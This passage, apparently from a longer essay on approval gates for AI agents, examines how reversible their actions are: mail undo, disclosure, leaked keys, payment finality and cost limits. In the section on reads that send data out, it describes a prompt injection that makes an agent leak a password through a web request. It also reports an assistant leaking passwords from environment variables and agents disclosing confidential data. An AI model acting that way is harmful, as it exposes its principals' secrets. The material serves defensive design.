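Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, tried to deal with such reactions in an e-mail server. Their example is an administrator who misconfigures a spam filter and loses mail for hours before finding the fault. Restoring a backup would discard everything users had done since it was made. Their system instead rewinds the server's storage to an earlier snapshot, lets the administrator repair the fault, and then replays the users' requests on the repaired server. In the notation above, this is an attempt to construct *r*(*s*) directly.

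For this to work, the log must record what each user asked for, such as deleting a particular message, rather than what the faulty server did. It also needs names that still refer to the same things after a repair. The standard protocol for reading mail can identify messages by their position in a folder, which changes when another message arrives or disappears, so Brown and Patterson gave each message a permanent identifier. The Git undo went wrong because it had no such name, and "one version before the latest" referred to a different version after the colleague's commit.

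Replay can still contradict what people remember. A message that someone read on Monday may vanish on Tuesday because the repaired filter now blocks it. The system ignores changes to anything that nobody has seen, since the repair is often meant to make them. When a message or folder that a user has seen is missing or different, the system usually puts a note in the mailbox to apologise and explain why. If the user deleted a message after reading text that the repair has since altered, the reason for deleting it may no longer hold. The system can therefore cancel the deletion during replay and leave the user to decide again.

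Once the server has told a sender outside the organisation that it could not deliver a message, the sender may have phoned or written to someone else, so the system will not deliver that message during a later replay. Brown and Patterson delayed this final failure notice, typically by four hours, to give the administrator time to fix a fault before the notice went out. The sender immediately received a provisional notice that delivery had failed and that the server would keep trying.

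Their tests simulated traffic from 10,000 users at peak load. The system added about half a second to a typical session of reading mail, and its log grew by an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users. Rewinding half an hour of traffic took almost ten minutes. Replay ran 1.3 times as fast as the original traffic, so it would have taken about 23 minutes more. Meanwhile, users could read their mail but not change anything, and new messages were delayed.

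The overhead seems modest, but Brown and Patterson left tests with human subjects for later work. They believed that users would accept altered mailboxes if someone explained the reason, because users already accepted virus filters that replace messages with notices. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a server can rewind and replay mail with tolerable overhead, but it doesn't show that an explanation is an adequate substitute for a message somebody has read.

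### Strong and weak reversibility

Most undo procedures, like this one, work for some reactions and not others. Planning researchers have terms for this, developed for actions with several possible outcomes. Kang and colleagues credit Chrpa and others (2024) with distinguishing weak from strong reversibility. An action is weakly reversible if at least one of its outcomes has an undo, and strongly reversible if every outcome does.

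To apply these terms to other people's reactions, let *R* be the set of responses that a rule covers. An action is weakly reversible if the principal has a suitable undo for at least one response in *R*, and strongly reversible if the principal has one for every response in *R*. The undo may differ between responses, so the principal must also be able to find out which response occurred. When an undo needs someone's consent, *R* should include their refusal.

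The classification also depends on what the undo must achieve. If it only has to restore the file's original contents, the agent's edit is strongly reversible, because writing back Waghmare and Sufi's saved copy works whatever the colleague has typed. If it has to preserve the colleague's work, the edit is only weakly reversible, because even the merge fails when the edits overlap.

Suppose the agent repairing the failing deployment finds the disk full and orders a larger one. An hour later, the engineer discovers that old log files were taking up the space, and cancels the order. Colombo and Pace describe how an online bookshop might process an order, and a disk supplier could work in the same way. It reduces its stock count, packs the item while charging the customer, and then books a courier. The result of the cancellation depends on how far the supplier has got:

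| When the cancellation arrives | What the supplier must do | Where this leaves the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Before processing starts | Delete the order | No disk and no charge |
| After packing and payment | Refund the money, unpack the disk and return it to stock | No disk, and a refund that may be less a fee |
| After the courier has collected it | Decide whether to accept a return | An unwanted disk, and a refund only if the supplier agrees |

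Once the agent submits the order, the buyer needs the supplier's cooperation to undo it, even before anyone starts packing. Cancelling then becomes gradually harder for the supplier as its staff pack and ship the disk. Colombo and Pace describe the same dependence from the seller's side. Their bookshop can roll an order back alone as long as it deals only with its own computers. Once it places an order with the shipping agent, it can only ask whether there is still time to cancel.

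The disk order is weakly reversible because the first row of the table is possible, but it is not strongly reversible if the supplier can ship at once. The gate has to decide before the agent places the order, when nobody knows how quickly the supplier will act. A label based on the first row would be wrong whenever the supplier was fast. Kang and colleagues' gate has a similar limitation because it checks a proposed undo against the state before the call and does not simulate what follows.

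Now suppose the supplier's terms allow free cancellation for two hours, with no charge or shipment before then. If the supplier keeps to its terms, cancellation works whatever else it does in that time, so the order is strongly reversible for two hours. The supplier could still break its terms or go bankrupt, but if *R* included every such possibility, almost no action involving another party would be strongly reversible. A sensible *R* consists of every response the other party can make without breaking a law or an agreement, plus any breach common enough to plan for.

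The rule for actions taken without human approval should require strong reversibility over a stated set of responses. Weak reversibility means only that things may turn out well, which is also true of many actions nobody would want an agent to take alone.

### Guards, locks and agreements

A rule writer can make more actions meet this standard by detecting other people's changes, preventing them, or arranging in advance how those people will respond.

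Before running the undo, a guard checks whether the affected item is still as the agent left it, and calls in a person if it isn't. Guards take little effort to add and prevent the worst result, an undo that silently destroys someone's work. But when a guard blocks the undo, the agent's mistake stays in place. A guarded undo is therefore safe but not reliable, and the reversibility label should not count a blocked undo as a recovery.

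Guards can also miss changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the colleague always finished before the undo began, so the tests do not cover a colleague who saves the file just after the guard has checked it. A database can usually prevent this by checking and changing a row in a single operation. Even then, a guard that compares values cannot detect that a colleague reviewed the agent's new value and chose to keep it. Recording who last approved the value would help, but only if people register their approval.

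Locks prevent others from changing an item until the principal has decided whether to keep the agent's action. They work well for short tasks. Gray reported that the largest banks and airlines of the time had about 100 transactions active at any instant, each lasting a second or two. If an agent's change waited overnight for review, everyone else who needed to change the item would have to wait too. Locks also can't cover systems outside the company's control, such as a supplier's warehouse. Long waits increase the number of transactions open at once, and with it the risk of deadlock, in which two transactions each wait for the other. Gray estimated that deadlocks rise with the fourth power of transaction size and the square of the number of simultaneous transactions, so ten times as many transactions would produce a hundred times as many deadlocks. He concluded that transactions should not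 hold locks while they wait, which means accepting that others will see and build on their changes.

The principal needs an agreement with outside parties, such as the cancellation terms in the disk example. Another kind of agreement lets the agent reserve first and confirm later. Restate, a maker of software for multi-step workflows, describes this arrangement in its documentation. The agent reserves a hotel room, completes the rest of its task, and then confirms or cancels the reservation. If the agent crashes and does neither, the reservation usually lapses, so the undo does not depend on the agent. The main weakness is that the reservation can also lapse before the agent has permission to confirm it. If it lasts thirty minutes and the reviewer takes an hour, the room may be gone.

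Such agreements also restrict the other party. Gray explained a stricter version, called two-phase commit, by comparing it to a wedding. A coordinator asks each participant whether it is ready, and a participant that answers "I do" can no longer withdraw while it waits for the coordinator to announce the result. A supplier that made this promise could not sell the disk to anyone else while it waited. Many suppliers will charge for that or refuse, and the agent's order then remains only weakly reversible.

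## Judging actions that disclose information

Disclosure means making information known to someone who did not have it, and the principal cannot undo it afterwards. When an order for a disk is cancelled, the supplier can restock the disk but can't forget what it learned from the order, such as the buyer's address. Deleting an email or a post removes a copy of the information, but the principal can't erase what a reader already knows. If the state boundary includes who knows a customer's diagnosis, an agent can add someone to that group by sending an email, but no tool call can remove them.

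The principal usually can't tell who has read the information. If a file was on a web page for an hour and nobody opened it, taking it down restores the earlier state exactly, but the principal can only claim this with a complete record of who opened the page. A company may keep such a record for its own server, but the sender of an email normally can't see what happens in the recipient's mailbox. A gate that requires evidence of an undo therefore has to treat the email as read.

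### Information that can lose its value

A leaked password lets its reader log in until someone changes it. After that, the reader knows a useless string of characters. Changing the password is compensation, because the reader's knowledge remains, but the principal regains control of the account. Nobody can do the same for a diagnosis, which stays true whatever the hospital does. Other kinds of information fall in between:

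| Information disclosed | What the principal can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | Replace it | Anything the reader did or copied first |
| Payment card number | Have the bank issue a new card | Fraudulent purchases, which the bank may refund |
| Financial results due on Friday | Publish them early | Profits from trading before publication |
| Trade secret | Ask a court to forbid its use | Competitors' knowledge of the process |
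| Diagnosis | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient's knowledge |

A leak listed at the top of the table can also cause one listed at the bottom. If someone uses a leaked database password to copy patients' records, changing the password afterwards does not make those records private again.

### Deleting the copies

Email recall is the most familiar way to try to take back a disclosure. Microsoft once said that 800,000 people a day tried it, with a success rate of 40%, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives a rate above 90% for a new version, which deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox on the server. The rate rose partly because the new version, unlike the old one, can delete messages that the recipient has already read. A recall therefore counts as a success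 whenever the message is deleted from the mailbox, so the rate doesn't show how many recipients never saw the message.

The new cloud-based version of recall also misses some copies. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that it can't retrieve a message the recipient has forwarded by hand, and that a mailbox on legal hold keeps the message for investigators. Until August 2026, recall worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) explains that recall now works across organisations, but only if the recipient's administrator has switched the feature on and approved the sender's organisation, so a sender still can't recall an email to a stranger.

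Deleting a public Git commit usually achieves even less. The developer moves the branch back to the previous version and overwrites the public copy, so comparing the branch before the mistake and after the deletion would show a perfect restoration. But the commit normally stays on the server, where anyone with its identifier can open it. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that removed commits may also survive in pull requests and in other people's copies of the project, which the owner can't clean.

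Commits that developers remove from GitHub can stay publicly accessible for years. Researchers had recovered the full contents of deleted commits by the time of *How bad can it git?* (2019). Truffle Security's *How to scan force pushed commits for secrets* puts the number of removed commits that are still publicly accessible in the tens of millions. In *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*, Brizinov opened one ten years after its removal, and found thousands of working keys and passwords in commits removed since 2020. One of them gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, a networking program that many large companies use. Deleting a whole repository may not help either. Leon explains in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* that GitHub by design keeps the commits as long as one public copy of the project, called a fork,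 still exists.

### Revoking leaked keys

Revoking a key works even if thousands of people have copied it, because the service stops accepting it. But most owners don't revoke leaked keys. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for keys and passwords, found 28.65 million new ones on GitHub in 2025. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that 64% of the keys the company confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian's summary gives the shares for later years as 66% for keys from 2023, 70% for 2024 and 77% for 2025. The small differences between years suggest that owners who don't revoke a key soon after the leak mostly never do.

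Telling the owners seems to make little difference. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* reports that a scan of two other code-hosting services, GitLab and Bitbucket, found about 22,000 working keys. The company notified users and service providers, and six months later 80.9% of the keys still worked. Nearly 64% of the developers had made no attempt to fix the leak. In a third of the repositories with working keys, someone had replaced the key in the current version of the file, but the original key was still readable in the file's history.

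GitGuardian attributes the delay to the work that revocation causes. A company may have copied one key into many programs, and revoking it stops them all from working until someone gives them the new one. Truffle Security points out that the developer who leaked the key may also lack permission to revoke it. Waghmare and Sufi's second requirement for exact restoration is that the principal can undo the action without another person's help, which that developer could not do.

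Speed matters because strangers find leaked keys quickly. When Truffle Security published a decoy key on each of three services, the one on GitHub recorded 43 uses in the first hour, the one on GitLab two, and the one on Bitbucket none in 48 hours. One decoy per service is a very small test, but it shows that revoking a key leaked on GitHub may undo the leak only if it happens within minutes. The company also built a program that detected a leaked GitHub key and revoked it 12 seconds after publication, before any of the scanners the company had observed would have found the key.

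These figures mostly describe human mistakes, but agents make the same ones. Over 2025, commits that developers wrote with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as public commits in general, according to GitGuardian. By December the rate had fallen to roughly the human level. A rule could reasonably classify a key leak as compensable if tested software revokes such keys automatically. If revocation depends on a person noticing the leak and deciding to act, the evidence suggests the key will probably keep working for years.

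### Legal duties to return or erase

A law can restrict what recipients do with information they already have. In US litigation, a party may normally withhold confidential communications with its lawyers, but it can lose this privilege by disclosing them. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a party that discloses such a document by mistake in a federal case keeps its privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the error and acted promptly to correct it. A judge can also order that neither side will lose its privilege through disclosures connected with a case, either in that case or in any other federal or state proceeding.

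The duty to give the document back comes from a different rule, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26. Once the sender claims privilege, the recipient must promptly return, destroy or set aside the document, and may not use it until the court has ruled on the claim. This is unusually strong compensation because it blocks the use the sender fears most. But the opposing lawyers still know what they read, and that may influence their questions. The remedy also requires a known recipient who is answerable to a court.

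The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further in some ways. Article 17 lets people require an organisation to erase data about them on any of six grounds, for example that the organisation no longer needs the data or used them unlawfully. Under Article 19, the organisation must then tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. But only the person the data describe has the right to erasure, so a company whose agent leaks a manufacturing process can't use it. The right also has five exceptions, including freedom of expression and legal claims.

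Compliance with the duty to erase personal data is uneven. In 2025, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, coordinated a review by 32 authorities. Almost two thirds of them rated compliance among the 764 organisations that responded as "average", according to the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Many organisations left backups out of erasure by default and gave no reason, and one assumed that personal data in emails didn't count. Most had received no erasure requests in the previous two years, so their procedures have rarely been used. A principal therefore can't be sure that a recipient with a duty to erase data will erase all of it.

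### Reads that send data out

A rule writer might hope to find disclosures by checking only calls that write or send something. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes. For how hard each is to undo, it marks reading as "n/a" and rates moving funds irreversible. *SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization for agents, similarly gives the lowest irreversibility score to reads that are safe to repeat.

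These ratings are correct only if reading affects nobody but the reader. To fetch a web page, an agent has to send the page's address to another computer, and an address can contain any text. Suppose the agent repairing the failing deployment searches the web for an error message that includes the database password. The search company now has the password. An attacker can cause the same kind of leak by hiding, in a document the agent reads, an instruction to fetch an address with the password attached.

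Reading a local file can also lead to a leak, because the contents enter the agent's context and may then go to the model's provider, into a log or into a later message. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant read all the computer's environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, and leaked some passwords that were in use.

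Whether a web request discloses anything depends on what the agent has already read. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that tracks this. Once an agent has read data, the gate treats any call that could send data out as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. Counting web reads as possible leaks greatly affects which attacks the gate stops. The approved list can still allow leaks, because a site the agent needs for its work may also let it post publicly.

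### When a notification counts as disclosure

Many ordinary changes trigger notifications. If every notification made a change irreversible, an agent could hardly update a shared document or a support ticket without asking. Waghmare and Sufi avoid this with a convention. They class an action as irreversible if it is meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if someone can delete the stored message afterwards. If an action changes something and merely triggers a notification, they rate it by whether the principal can undo the change.

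An agent might edit a document that its company shares with a client, using a service that emails the client a summary of each edit. Under the convention, the edit is restorable because the service keeps the old version. But if the agent pasted in another client's prices, the summary discloses them as effectively as an email written for that purpose. The rating also conflicts with Waghmare and Sufi's own third requirement, that no outsider has seen the changed state. They acknowledge that the line between intended disclosure and incidental notification needs clearer guidance.

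Reviewers could classify a calendar invitation in two ways. One could say that the agent created a calendar entry, which it can delete, and that the email to the guests was incidental. Another could say that the email was intended delivery, because the purpose of an invitation is to tell the guests. Neither reading depends on what the invitation reveals. An invitation titled "Team lunch" is harmless, but one titled "Redundancy meeting with Maria" may do damage even if the agent cancels it a minute later. It is also unclear who counts as "outsiders". Maria's colleagues are insiders if the principal is the company, but not if the principal is the manager who wanted to keep the meeting private.

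Under the convention, a public post is clearly irreversible even if the agent deletes it after ten seconds. This seems right, although quite possibly nobody saw the post. The principal can't establish that nobody did, and some followers may have received the text as an alert on their phones. If the platform instead held each post for ten seconds before publishing it, cancelling during that time would prevent the disclosure.

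The first two cases go wrong because a reader learns the same thing whether or not the agent meant to deliver it. A better test is whether the call makes content available, by any route, to someone who could not already open its source. Copying prices from an internal file into the client's document does this before any notification goes out. A rule can exempt an email that says only "this document has changed", since it reveals very little, and so keep the practical benefit of the convention.

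This test would also require many unnecessary approvals. Software often can't tell which files influenced a sentence an agent writes, so the cautious assumption is that the sentence may reveal anything the agent has read during the session. After the agent opens one confidential file, almost everything it writes to a wider audience would need approval, including sentences that have nothing to do with the file.

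### Whether to grade disclosures

The simplest policy treats all disclosure as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) does this by calling an effect irreversible if the system running the agent can't restore the earlier state alone, and it lists sending an email and posting to a public channel as examples. The gate can apply such a rule from the tool's name, so it doesn't have to interpret the message or rely on the agent's judgment of what is confidential, which may be poor. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that agents disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 simulated business tasks. Cyberhaven, which ran the test, sells data security products, and the tasks involved publishing, so the figure is not a rate for everyday work.

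The drawback is that emailing a colleague "the site is back up" gets the same label as publishing a customer database. This adds to the requests that tired reviewers approve without reading.

*Agent Meltdowns* (2026), which classifies agents' misbehaviour, grades the severity of unwanted disclosures by content and reach. Private metadata or a small snippet counts as medium. Secret values, confidential files, and broad or persistent exposure count as high, and no disclosure counts as low. These grades can help decide which messages a person should check, but they measure harm rather than reversibility. A message saying "The site is back up" is harmless but can't be unsent. Calling it reversible because it is harmless would make the label depend on an estimate of harm, which the reversibility criterion was supposed to avoid.

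It is better to record disclosure separately from whether the earlier state can be restored. *SoK* scores data sensitivity and irreversibility separately. Protective Computing's *Reversibility Boundary Table* (2026), from a small software project, has the label "Reversible with disclosure boundary" for cases that involve disclosure but where the product's own state may be recoverable. With separate records, a reviewer of the edit with the wrong prices would see that the old paragraph can be restored and that the client may have read the new one.

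Content and audience sometimes affect how reversible a disclosure is. Leaking a key is more reversible than leaking a diagnosis because someone can cancel the key, and disclosing a document to an opposing lawyer is more reversible than publishing it because a court can forbid the lawyer to use it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, an organisation may never lower the class of a disclosure. This is a sensible default because people rarely revoke leaked keys. The only exception that seems justified is for keys that software revokes automatically, and it should cover only the loss of the key itself.

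An organisation can still let an agent send routine messages by authorising particular irreversible actions in advance. It should first specify who can receive the messages, because software can check a recipient's address far more reliably than it can judge whether a paragraph is confidential. Other people may still see a message, since any recipient can forward it. For the failing deployment, the engineer could let the agent post to the team's private channel using a template with spaces for the version number and the time. Before the agent searches the web for an error message, software could remove anything that looks like a password or customer data, and flag text it can't classify for the engineer to review.

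## Setting limits on the cost, delay and residue of an undo

Compensation, such as replacing a leaked key or cancelling a hotel booking for a fee, leads to an acceptable state but not to the earlier one. Once someone has defined what the state includes, it is either restored or not, but compensation can be more or less acceptable. One company might gladly pay $40 to cancel a mistaken booking, while another would want the agent to have asked first.

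A rule can make the question yes-or-no again by setting limits. For an undo *u*, let *C*(*u*) be its cost, *T*(*u*) the time it takes and *D*(*u*) the set of differences in its residue. The action counts as compensable if the principal has an undo for which

*C*(*u*) ≤ *c*, *T*(*u*) ≤ *t* and *D*(*u*) ⊆ *A*

where *c* and *t* are the limits and *A* is the list of differences the principal will accept. In exact restoration, *D*(*u*) is empty, but the other two limits still matter. A backup that returns every file perfectly after three weeks is little use to a shop that can't trade without them.

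### What makes an outcome acceptable

Papers on agents differ on what makes the result of an undo acceptable. Waghmare and Sufi require an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a "bounded, knowable cost". Zhai and colleagues require a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. *Mnemosyne* (2026), which describes a transaction system for AI-generated workflows, requires the compensation to restore certain invariants (conditions that must always hold) and to keep the history of what happened.

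These tests can disagree. Suppose an agent books a hotel for the wrong week, cancels for a $40 fee and books the right week. The outcome passes Zhai and colleagues' test because the user now has the room they want. It also passes the invariant test if the only invariant is that every payment has a matching entry in the accounts, since the fee has an entry. It passes Waghmare and Sufi's test only if the principal was willing to lose $40. Invariants are the easiest of these for software to check, but the check misses any loss that no invariant covers.

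Papers also classify messages differently because they disagree about residue. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats an erroneous notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi call both irreversible. A correction is quick and costs almost nothing, so the dispute is only over whether the principal can accept that somebody has read the first message.

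The cost of an undo also depends on whose costs the rule includes. A cardholder who wins a dispute with a shop gets the money back at the shop's expense. If the rule includes only the principal's costs, the purchase looks cheap to undo. A company that wants to keep its suppliers could add a separate limit on what its undos cost other people.

### When a cost is prohibitive

Zhai and colleagues call an action irreversible if no compensation exists "or its cost is prohibitive". They don't say what makes a cost prohibitive, so different people will classify the same action differently. Waghmare and Sufi have the same problem in the class just below irreversible, where "unbounded effort" makes an action hard to recover rather than compensable. Kang and colleagues score each action on a scale instead, but their gate still needs a threshold for rejecting calls.

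The vague phrase also causes an error in Zhai and colleagues' theory. They claim that once an irreversible action conflicts with the user's new instructions, nobody can fully satisfy those instructions. Their proof assumes that irreversible actions have no compensation, so it ignores those whose compensation is merely too expensive. For example, a company might have to pay $20,000 to cancel a conference centre booking, which may be prohibitive but is still possible.

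Their model of what a change of mind costs is more useful. When new instructions arrive, the agent goes back to an earlier step, undoes what it has done since, and continues from there. The total cost is

AdaptCost = *C*_comp + *C*_waste

The first term is the cost of the compensating actions, and the second is the work the agent throws away. Suppose an agent has sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user decides on an outdoor barbecue instead. Sending a corrected proposal adds to the first term, and discarding the dinner menu adds to the second. The paper measures both in "abstract cost units", so anyone applying the formula has to decide how many discarded steps are equivalent to a $40 fee.

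Zhai and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how costs grow, that the agent should go back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. But their proof covers only rollbacks that undo everything after the chosen point. If the agent books a flight and then a hotel, and the user decides to take the train instead, the hotel may still be suitable. The algorithm would cancel both bookings, which might incur a hotel fee that cancelling only the flight would avoid.

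They tested the method on StreamBench, a benchmark they built from three office tasks of 12 to 15 steps each: planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report. In the main experiment, the new instructions arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| What the agent did with the new instructions | Average score | Steps discarded per run |
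|---|---|---|
| Had them from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Went back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undid everything and restarted | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Carried on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignored them | 1.99 | 0 |

Going back to the conflict clearly saved work compared with restarting, with little or no loss of quality. The evidence that it works better than carrying on is weaker. Zhai and colleagues varied the share of tools that were reversible or had no effect. At the three levels that included compensable or irreversible tools, going back scored higher than carrying on at one, the same at another and slightly lower at the third.

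The tools in StreamBench were simulations, each already labeled with its reversibility class. The results therefore show how much work an agent can save if the labels are right, but not whether anyone could label a real airline's booking tool correctly. A fixed label also can't represent a cancellation that is free in the morning and costs $120 in the evening. A separate experiment, with a scripted stand-in for the language model, varied when the correction arrived. The agent wasted nothing if the correction came before any compensable or irreversible action, but discarded 2.1 steps on average if it came after all of them.

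### How long an undo stays available

A recovery window is the period in which an undo is available. It has to be long enough for someone to notice the mistake, decide what to do and start the undo, and sometimes to finish it.

The windows below range from seconds to more than a year. The figures for email and deleted data come from Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* and Google Cloud's *Soft delete*. The card figures come from a US federal regulation, the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, and *Dispute timeframes*, a guide by the payment processor Adyen. The figure for ACH, the US network for batch transfers such as wage payments, comes from the rules of Nacha, its governing body.

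| Action | Recovery window | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email from Gmail | 5 seconds by default, 30 at most | The sender clicks "Undo" in time |
| Deleting data from Google Cloud Storage | 7 days by default, 90 at most | The owner has not switched the protection off |
| Charging a US consumer's credit card | 60 days after the first statement showing the charge | The charge meets the legal definition of a billing error |
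| Buying by card, under the card networks' rules | Usually 120 days, and up to 540 for some Visa and Mastercard purchases | The cardholder has valid grounds for a dispute |
| Sending money by ACH | 5 banking days after settlement | The payment has a specified error, such as a wrong amount |
| Sending an instant bank transfer | Usually none | The recipient may agree to send the money back |

If deleted data can be restored for only seven days, the restoration itself may take up most of that time. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* gives a rate of about 10 million objects an hour, so restoring a billion objects takes about 100 hours. That leaves less than three days to notice the deletion. The undo also leaves residue, since restored objects have new creation dates and Google Cloud can't restore the access policies of deleted managed folders. Keeping deleted data restorable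 costs money even if nobody restores it. In Google Cloud's example, a company that deletes 100,000 gigabytes over a year pays about $460 in total to keep each object for a week after deletion.

An agent's own actions can also prevent a restore. If it deletes the whole project, nobody can use soft delete to restore the data inside. Soft delete can take up to 30 seconds to work fully after it is switched on, so an agent that switches it on and immediately deletes a file may lose that file permanently.

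Card disputes have the longest windows but narrow grounds. The federal regulation covers charges by someone without authority to use the card, and charges for goods or services that the buyer did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. If an agent has permission to use the card and books the wrong week, the hotel has still provided what the agent ordered, so the customer may have no valid claim. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), US law presumes that an electronic transfer from a consumer's account was authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Goodwin adds that credit card law gives consumers more room to back out.

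Whether an agent's purchase is compensable or irreversible may also depend on the card used. The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments* reports that American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network.

A card dispute can also exceed a limit on delay, because the federal regulation gives the card issuer two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve it. If the issuer credits the customer and learns after that deadline that the charge was correct, it can't reverse the credit.

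Bank transfers are generally harder to reverse than card payments. The essay *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* ranks wire transfers as less reversible than card payments because banks often fail when they try to recall a wire. It puts irrevocable instant payments in the least reversible group, along with most confirmed blockchain transfers. In the European Union, an instant payment in euros has to arrive within ten seconds, which is too fast for most people to notice a mistake.

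### Whether holding an action makes it reversible

Gmail's "Undo" button cancels a message before anyone receives it. The University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail can't recall mail it has sent, so it waits a few seconds before sending to give the sender time to cancel.

Holding a message therefore splits sending into queueing, which is exactly restorable until the timer runs out, and delivery, which is as irreversible as before. The agent causes both with one call, so the call is restorable at first and becomes irreversible later, without the agent doing anything more.

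The delay helps only if something can happen during it that would stop a mistake. If an agent sends an email with a 30-second hold while everyone is asleep, the same email goes out 30 seconds later. Software could check the recipient's address during the hold, but it could also do that before the send call. A hold is more useful when the agent's next step reveals the mistake, for example if it opens the attachment to summarise it and finds the wrong customer's invoice.

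A hold also differs from an approval rule because the email is sent if nobody responds, whereas an approval rule would block it. A hold therefore reverses the default of refusal that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. A rule writer should count a held action as reversible only if a person or program reliably checks it before the timer runs out and can still cancel it.

### How payment law decides when a payment is final

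Payment systems also need rules for when an action becomes irreversible. *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, the international standards from a committee of central banks (CPMI) and an organisation of securities regulators (IOSCO), requires each system's rules to define clearly when settlement is final and when a participant may no longer revoke an unsettled payment. For example, a system might refuse revocations from 3 p.m. and settle at 5 p.m., so the payer can't stop a payment between those times even though the money hasn't moved.

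The Reserve Bank of Australia's standards for clearing houses, *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012), call final settlement "a legally defined moment". A bank's computers could change the balances back as easily a minute after that moment as a minute before, but settlement affects whether anyone has the right to make the bank do so.

A final payment may still be compensated for. If a shop refunds a customer, it makes a new payment in the opposite direction, and the first one stays final. *Task-State Governance* and Zhai and colleagues both give settled payments as examples of irreversible actions. That is true of the original transfer, but a buyer can often get the money back if the seller promises refunds.

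An organisation can use the same method for systems it controls. It could declare that an agent's edits to a document become final at midnight, and keep the old versions until then. But it can't require a supplier to accept cancellations until midnight, because the supplier hasn't agreed. Even in payment law, agreement is hard to establish across borders. The Reserve Bank of Australia says a system that operates across borders generally needs a legal opinion to determine when finality occurs.

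A firm deadline also protects the people expecting a payment. The Reserve Bank of Australia wants clearing houses to stop participants from revoking payments on their own after a cut-off, because others could run short of money they were counting on. It also wants settlement by the end of the intended day, since a participant could default overnight and leave the others with losses. A longer recovery window would help a payer who made a mistake, but it would increase the risk for everyone waiting for the money.

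### One booking under two cost limits

Suppose an agent books a $400 flight at 10 a.m. on Monday, for departure at 6 p.m. on Friday, and picks the wrong city. Cancellation is free for 24 hours and then costs $120 until departure, after which the airline refunds nothing. The company's rule lets the agent book alone if undoing a mistake would cost no more than a set limit.

| When the company finds the mistake | Loss | With a $50 limit | With a $500 limit |
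|---|---|---|---|
| Monday afternoon | $0 | Compensable | Compensable |
| Wednesday | $120 | Too expensive to count as compensable | Compensable |
| After departure on Friday | $400 | Irreversible | Irreversible, though the loss is under the limit |

In the bottom row, the company can't cancel the booking at any price, but it could buy another ticket for $400 and send the traveller to the right city. If the rule counts that as compensation, the booking is compensable under the $500 limit even after the plane has left. When a cost limit is higher than the price of the purchase, the company can meet it by paying for a replacement, so the rule limits spending without testing whether anyone can undo the purchase.

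The gate has to label the booking on Monday morning, before anyone knows when the mistake will be noticed. If a manager checks all bookings every afternoon, the company will cancel for free. If the manager checks them on Wednesdays, cancelling costs $120, and a monthly check will probably come too late. The label should therefore reflect the airline's terms at the next scheduled check, not its best terms.

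The rule also has to specify whether the limit applies to the average loss or the worst one. Suppose the company finds 80% of mistaken bookings on the first day, 15% later but before departure, and 5% after departure. The average loss per mistake is

0.80 × $0 + 0.15 × $120 + 0.05 × $400 = $38

That is within the $50 limit, although one mistake in five costs more than $50. The calculation also assumes that every cancellation succeeds. A limit on delay could change the label again. If the rule requires the money back within a week and the airline takes ten days to pay refunds, even a free cancellation on Monday doesn't satisfy the rule.

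A limit on each booking doesn't limit the total. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* argues that companies can budget for ordinary fraud because the losses are mostly independent, whereas an agent may repeat one mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. If the agent books 100 people to the wrong city and the company finds out on Wednesday, it loses $12,000, though every booking was within the $500 limit. Waghmare and Sufi suggest requiring either approval or a budget agreed in advance for compensable actions. The gate could subtract each booking's largest possible loss from that budget and ask a person when the budget runs out.

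### Why waiting can also be irreversible

If better information will arrive later, taking an irreversible action now gives up the chance to use it. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this is a reason to avoid such actions even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average result. Their example was the decision whether to develop wild land when the benefits are uncertain and nobody can restore the land afterwards.

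The same reasoning applies to a plane ticket. Suppose a trip is worth $600 to a company if a meeting goes ahead. There is a 70% chance that it will, and the company will find out tomorrow. A non-refundable ticket costs $300 today and $350 tomorrow.

Buy today: 0.7 × $600 − $300 = $120

Wait: 0.7 × ($600 − $350) = $175

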